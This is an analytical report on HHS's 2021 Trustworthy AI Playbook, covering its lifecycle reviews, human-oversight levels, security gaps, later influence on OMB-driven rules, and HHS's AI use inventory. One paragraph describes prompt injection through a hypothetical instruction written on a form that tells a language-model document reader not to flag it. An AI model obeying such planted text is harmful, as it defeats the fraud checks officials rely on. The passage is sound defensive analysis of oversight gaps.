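The relevant measure is precision, the share of flags that are correct. HHS defines precision in the appendix and suggests setting a threshold for it, but leaves it out of the sample criteria. The document reader could have the same problem. If anomalies are rare, officials will spend most of their time on false alarms and may stop taking the notifications seriously.

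At the risk validation review, reviewers check the results against the requirements from the design phase. They also review any decision to accept some bias and check whether the people who will use the outputs can understand them. The sponsor has to approve the test results before the system goes live.

### Running it, and retiring it

Once the document reader is in use, the custodian watches for data drift, a change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate. A redesigned form or a new group of clinics could cause it. The team logs every change to the model, tests performance before and after, and keeps enough records for an auditor to tell which version produced which output. It updates the privacy assessment after any major change, and at least every three years. If a vendor stores sensitive data, HHS recommends frequent and random audits of the vendor's sites.

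In HHS's example for this phase, a new law makes a benefits chatbot out of date a year after launch. The team has to update the answers, test again for fairness and review the privacy assessment.

The yearly review covers all of this, along with whether the system still serves its original purpose and whether the sponsor and custodian have reaffirmed their roles. The agency should repeat this last check whenever either of them leaves, so that someone is always in charge of the system.

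### Who can overrule the system

HHS lists three levels of human supervision. With a human "in the loop", the AI makes recommendations and a person decides. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the system and takes over if something goes wrong. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can override the AI, although HHS states on the next page, in the appendix, that "all AI solutions require human oversight."

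HHS took these levels from GAO, which had taken them from a framework published in Singapore. GAO's example of a system without human override is Mayhem, which won a Pentagon contest in 2016 by finding and patching software flaws on its own. HHS gives no example of its own and doesn't say when a health department could use such a system.

The two statements are compatible if "oversight" means only that a sponsor and a custodian answer for the system. Oversight of that kind would do little for someone whose benefits the system had wrongly stopped. HHS says that the right level of supervision depends on a system's objectives and risks, but does not tie the levels to the impact score. The score gives human review very little weight. If the document reader acted without any review, its total would rise from 80 to 85, and it would still be rated high. A rule against using the third level for systems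 rated high or critical would have helped.

Even a human in the loop may see only part of what a system does. Officials review only the documents that the software flags. If it wrongly passes a document, nobody looks at it, so in practice the software has made the final decision. The agency would also need to check a random sample of unflagged documents, which HHS does not mention in its example.

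### What the 2021 text does not cover

HHS wrote the playbook more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot in HHS's example covers a limited set of subjects, and the team has to find "gaps in trained responses". A general-purpose chatbot can answer almost anything but sometimes makes up the answer, and the playbook has no guidance on invented facts. The playbook's performance measures, such as precision, suit models that sort cases into categories. They are hard to apply to a written summary of a patient's file, which could be wrong in many ways.

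The reviews are also designed for systems with a defined purpose. A division that gives its staff a general-purpose chatbot can't list everything they will use it for. The reviews don't help much either when an employee pastes health records into a public chatbot, because there is no project to review.

The playbook's security guidance is also out of date. HHS lists four kinds of attack on AI: altering inputs to fool a model, contaminating its training data, planting a hidden flaw in the model, and working out the model's contents from its answers. It does not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. If the agency rebuilt the document reader with a language model, somebody could write an instruction on a form telling the software not to flag it. This resembles altering an input, but HHS's suggested defenses, such as training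 on altered examples, would probably not be enough to protect a model that follows instructions in ordinary language.

The playbook is more useful for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. HHS borrowed a definition of a digital worker that includes agents, and it makes sense to give an agent its own identity, minimal access and a responsible human. But a team can score an agent's access only if it knows in advance what the agent will use. HHS has no advice on agents that write their own code or hand tasks to other agents.

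Federal guidance on these questions is still unsettled. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held that November on NIST's next steps.

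## What changed at HHS afterwards

The playbook could have influenced HHS by being cited in later documents, by shaping later rules, or by changing how teams ran their projects. Changing how teams worked was its purpose, and is the hardest effect to demonstrate. A citation shows only that someone had read the playbook, and a rule may resemble it because both drew on the same earlier document.

### Who used the six principles

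The most thorough use of the playbook is NORC's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (TAI) for Patient-Centered Outcomes Research (PCOR)* (2023). HHS's planning and evaluation office hired NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to work out how the playbook's six principles apply to research that helps patients compare their options for care. HHS pays for some of this research through a trust fund. NORC used the playbook as its "foundation" but noted that it doesn't explicitly address research. NORC also reviewed the literature and held eleven discussions with experts inside and outside government.

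The experts found privacy the easiest principle to apply. They thought transparency was difficult when nobody can explain how a model reaches its decisions, and nearly all of them considered fairness the hardest principle to define and apply. They also wanted the safety principle to emphasize protecting people from harm caused by AI in research more, which is a fair criticism because the principle is mostly about security. The experts agreed that the six principles cover all the important ethical issues, but they were commenting on HHS's list rather than writing their own.

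NORC ended its report with 15 considerations for researchers and 14 ways for the trust fund to help, such as paying for standard datasets and guides to evaluation. It left out generative AI and warned readers not to treat anything in the report as an official HHS position. Two years after the playbook's date, part of HHS still took it seriously enough to pay for more advice based on it. The playbook did influence what people wrote, but NORC did not study whether any project had followed the principles.

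Outside government, the University of California, San Francisco, based its 2024 summary of trustworthy AI on the playbook.

CMS has its own AI playbook and dates the first version to 15 September 2021, the same month as the HHS playbook. Two CMS employees, Andrés Colón and Rick Lee, helped develop and review the HHS playbook, and the two documents share contributors. Because the dates are so close, people who knew each other were probably working on similar documents at the same time, rather than CMS basing its first version on the finished HHS playbook. The CMS playbook includes a maturity model for the organization and an assessment of CMS's own maturity, both of which the HHS playbook lacks.

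### The chapter for regulators

HHS can affect far more AI through regulation than through its own projects. In the playbook's last chapter, HHS gives divisions a few questions to ask under each principle before they regulate, and an example of a rule that might follow:

| Principle | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Fair/impartial | Bias reviews or measures for data, models and outcomes |
| Transparent/explainable | Required disclosure of information |
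| Responsible/accountable | Traceability or credentials |
| Safe/secure | Minimum security controls |
| Privacy | Removing identifying details from health information |
| Robust/reliable | Minimum levels of model performance |

These are reasonable ideas, but the chapter has almost nothing on how to choose a performance threshold or who would check that a company had met it. The office also recommended that divisions tell it their regulatory priorities to help it communicate with the White House and Congress.

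The appendix lists eleven statutes. According to HHS, nine authorize it to regulate AI in the private sector and two might do so indirectly. Five of the nine are laws against discrimination. Others cover medical devices, mammography and health information technology.

One entry in the appendix has a serious mistake. HHS describes the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the source of the FDA's authority over medical devices, but gives it the name and citation of Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education. The mistake remained after a review by eleven people, one of them from the FDA, so it seems unlikely that many regulators were using the appendix.

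Another entry covers the power of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) to certify health records software. ONC used this power in December 2023 to issue a rule known as HTI-1. The rule requires developers of certified software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the tools' training data and how the developers tested them for fairness. The aim is to help hospitals and doctors judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Developers also have to analyze risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.

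Those eight qualities match five of the playbook's six principles, all except accountability. Two ONC employees had also helped with the playbook, so some influence is plausible. But NIST had published a very similar list in its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and ONC had been certifying software for more than a decade, so ONC could easily have written the same rule without the playbook. The rule's test is also better in one respect, because "appropriate" and "effective" prompt a hospital to ask whether a tool suits its patients and helps them, which none of the playbook's six principles do.

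In December 2025, two years after introducing the requirement for developers to supply this information, HHS proposed to remove it in a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. The playbook had suggested disclosure requirements as an example of what a regulator could do, and this was HHS's main one for health software.

### From advice to requirements

The larger change was in the rules for HHS's own AI. On 28 March 2024 OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum safeguards for federal AI that could affect people's safety or rights. HHS's AI office had only offered advice in the playbook, but in HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) it told divisions to apply the safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI until they did.

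HHS had set up an AI Governance Board under the deputy secretary, asked every division to name a senior liaison for AI, and begun reviewing AI policies across the department. The plan cites Executive Order 13960 but not the playbook, which was meant to become a framework for later HHS policies. HHS promised to update its "existing internal AI principles", which may have included the playbook's six, but it organized the work around OMB's requirements.

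Under the plan, HHS intended to review AI through the authority to operate and the department's standard project life cycle, which the playbook's reviews also rely on. But other HHS IT projects go through both processes too, so the overlap is weak evidence that HHS borrowed from the playbook.

The Trump administration kept compulsory safeguards. M-25-21, which OMB issued on 3 April 2025, replaced the separate labels for safety and rights with a single category, high-impact AI. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, give those affected a human review and a chance to appeal. It must stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risks. The playbook had recommended testing and monitoring but did not require HHS divisions to do either.

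HHS responded on 30 September 2025 with a second plan, its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, which gave divisions until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. The plan doesn't mention the playbook either. In 2024 HHS had said that it would write a procedure for waivers during fiscal year 2025 and expected to develop a standard way of categorizing AI uses. It was still planning both when the second plan came out, on the last day of that fiscal year. It was also still developing a maturity model, four years after Mek had said the playbook would include one.

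The department's new AI strategy has the same date, although HHS released it in December 2025. In it, HHS states that "to date" it has modeled its internal risk management guidance on NIST's framework. That can't be true of the playbook, which is 16 months older than the framework. Whoever wrote the strategy had either forgotten the playbook or no longer counted it as guidance. They may also have forgotten the department's earlier AI strategies. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill introduced the document as "version 1.0" of the HHS AI strategy, but HHS had published a strategy in January 2021 and the *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* in January 2025.

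The department's own plans for managing AI don't mention the playbook, which suggests that it never became the normal way of managing AI at HHS. Some staff could still be using it, since a project manager could work from the checklists without citing them.

The strategy proposes some metrics that the playbook lacked, including the share of high-impact uses that have completed assessments and independent reviews. If HHS published this figure every year, it would be direct evidence of what teams do. Its usefulness depends on how many uses HHS counts as high-impact.

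### What the inventory shows

Mek's office first counted just over 100 uses of AI. HHS reported 163 in its 2023 inventory and 271 in 2024. The 2025 figure was 447, the most of any agency, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That was a 65% rise in a year, while the total for all reporting agencies rose 105%, to 3,611. AI use was growing quickly across the government, so there is no good reason to credit the playbook for the growth at HHS.

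The inventory still helps in judging Mek's complaint that projects were stuck at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the 271 uses in 2024, 104 were in operation, 116 had not got past acquisition or development, and the other 51 were being put into use or had been retired. Some of the 116 were probably new, and only a similar breakdown from 2021 would show whether things had improved.

HHS's use of AI grew, but the number of uses under the compulsory safeguards did not. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that HHS put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the high-impact category. In 2024 it had applied the earlier labels to four uses, none of which was among the two. High-impact uses made up about 12% of the inventory across the government and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which also runs health care programs. NASA reported only one among its 425 uses,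 but unlike HHS, it does not decide who gets health coverage.

HHS also listed 13 uses that OMB's memorandum presumes to be high-impact but that the department decided were not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, suspected HHS of reading the definition opportunistically. That may be right, but even if HHS had counted all 13, high-impact uses would have been only about 3% of its inventory. Either most of its AI does low-stakes work, or HHS never presumed some consequential uses to be high-impact. A possible example of the latter is a planned generative AI tool that would do the first round of scoring on nursing scholarship essays. HHS does not list it as presumed high-impact.

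One of the 13 closely resembles the document reader in the playbook. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of HHS's Administration for Children and Families, uses a Palantir system to extract information about parents from notices concerning children separated from their families. Staff can then search the information and follow up when something is missing. HHS labeled the system safety-impacting in 2024 but decided a year later that it was not high-impact, because it only extracts data and its output is not "a principal basis" for a significant decision.

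This argument has some merit, because copying a parent's details from a notice is not the same as deciding what happens to a child. But if the system misses a detail or gets one wrong, officials may not follow up, which could seriously affect the family. The playbook's scoring method would have rated the system "high" for its personal data alone, but the separate testing HHS recommended for that rating was optional. M-25-21 is binding, but an agency can avoid its requirements by deciding that a system falls outside the definition.

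HHS's classification also meant that the April 2026 deadline would affect very little. The inventory listed both high-impact systems as not yet deployed. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children. The other is a CMS system for checking identities, and its status is unclear because its entry also gives 2024 as the year a contractor began using it. Apart from that system, HHS reported no high-impact AI in use that it would have had to fix or switch off. Meeting the deadline would therefore be poor evidence that HHS had made its AI safer.

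The public has few ways to check these decisions. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that HHS's inventory was among the more detailed for 2025. But HealthLeaders pointed out that the inventory left questions unanswered about how HHS monitors AI for harm, handles appeals and uses public feedback.

Even with better data, the playbook's effect would be hard to isolate. From 2024, a team that tested its model for bias might have been following OMB's requirements, NIST's framework or its own division's rules. The best period to study would be September 2021 to March 2024, before OMB issued M-24-10, when teams had less other guidance to follow. A convincing study would identify projects that reviewers changed or stopped because of the playbook's questions, and compare them with projects in divisions that did not use it.

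### HHS in late 2026

The playbook was voluntary, so it needed someone senior to promote it, and Mek did not stay long. Greg Singleton took over in March 2022, about two months after the playbook's public release, according to Potomac Officers Club's *HHS Appoints Micky Tripathi as Acting Chief AI Officer*. Tripathi followed in 2024, and Clark Minor was acting chief AI officer by September 2025. In November 2026, FedScoop's *Patrick Newbold to depart as top CMS tech official* reported that David Hong was both acting chief information officer and acting head of AI. At least five people have led the department's AI work in under six years, three of them in an acting capacity.

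The AI office has also moved. In 2024 it was part of the health IT division. Under HHS's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2026), the chief AI officer reports to the chief information officer, who now reports directly to the secretary. The AI office still has the job of developing guidance for "responsible and trustworthy use of AI", so it could revise the playbook.

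A revised playbook would have to account for how differently HHS now uses AI. HHS has made ChatGPT available to all its employees, and CMS officials have often said that roughly 80% of their workforce uses AI tools. Much of the AI use at HHS now consists of employees asking a chatbot for help, which the playbook's reviews were not designed for.

OMB cited Executive Order 13960 as a basis for M-25-21 in April 2025 and was still citing it in 2026. In its September 2025 compliance plan, HHS wrote that it was reviewing all its IT policies and guidance and would "dispense with burdensome and unmandated directives". The playbook, which HHS wrote to carry out the order, was unmandated. It is not clear whether HHS has formally withdrawn it, and because it is advice, it can fall out of use without being repealed.
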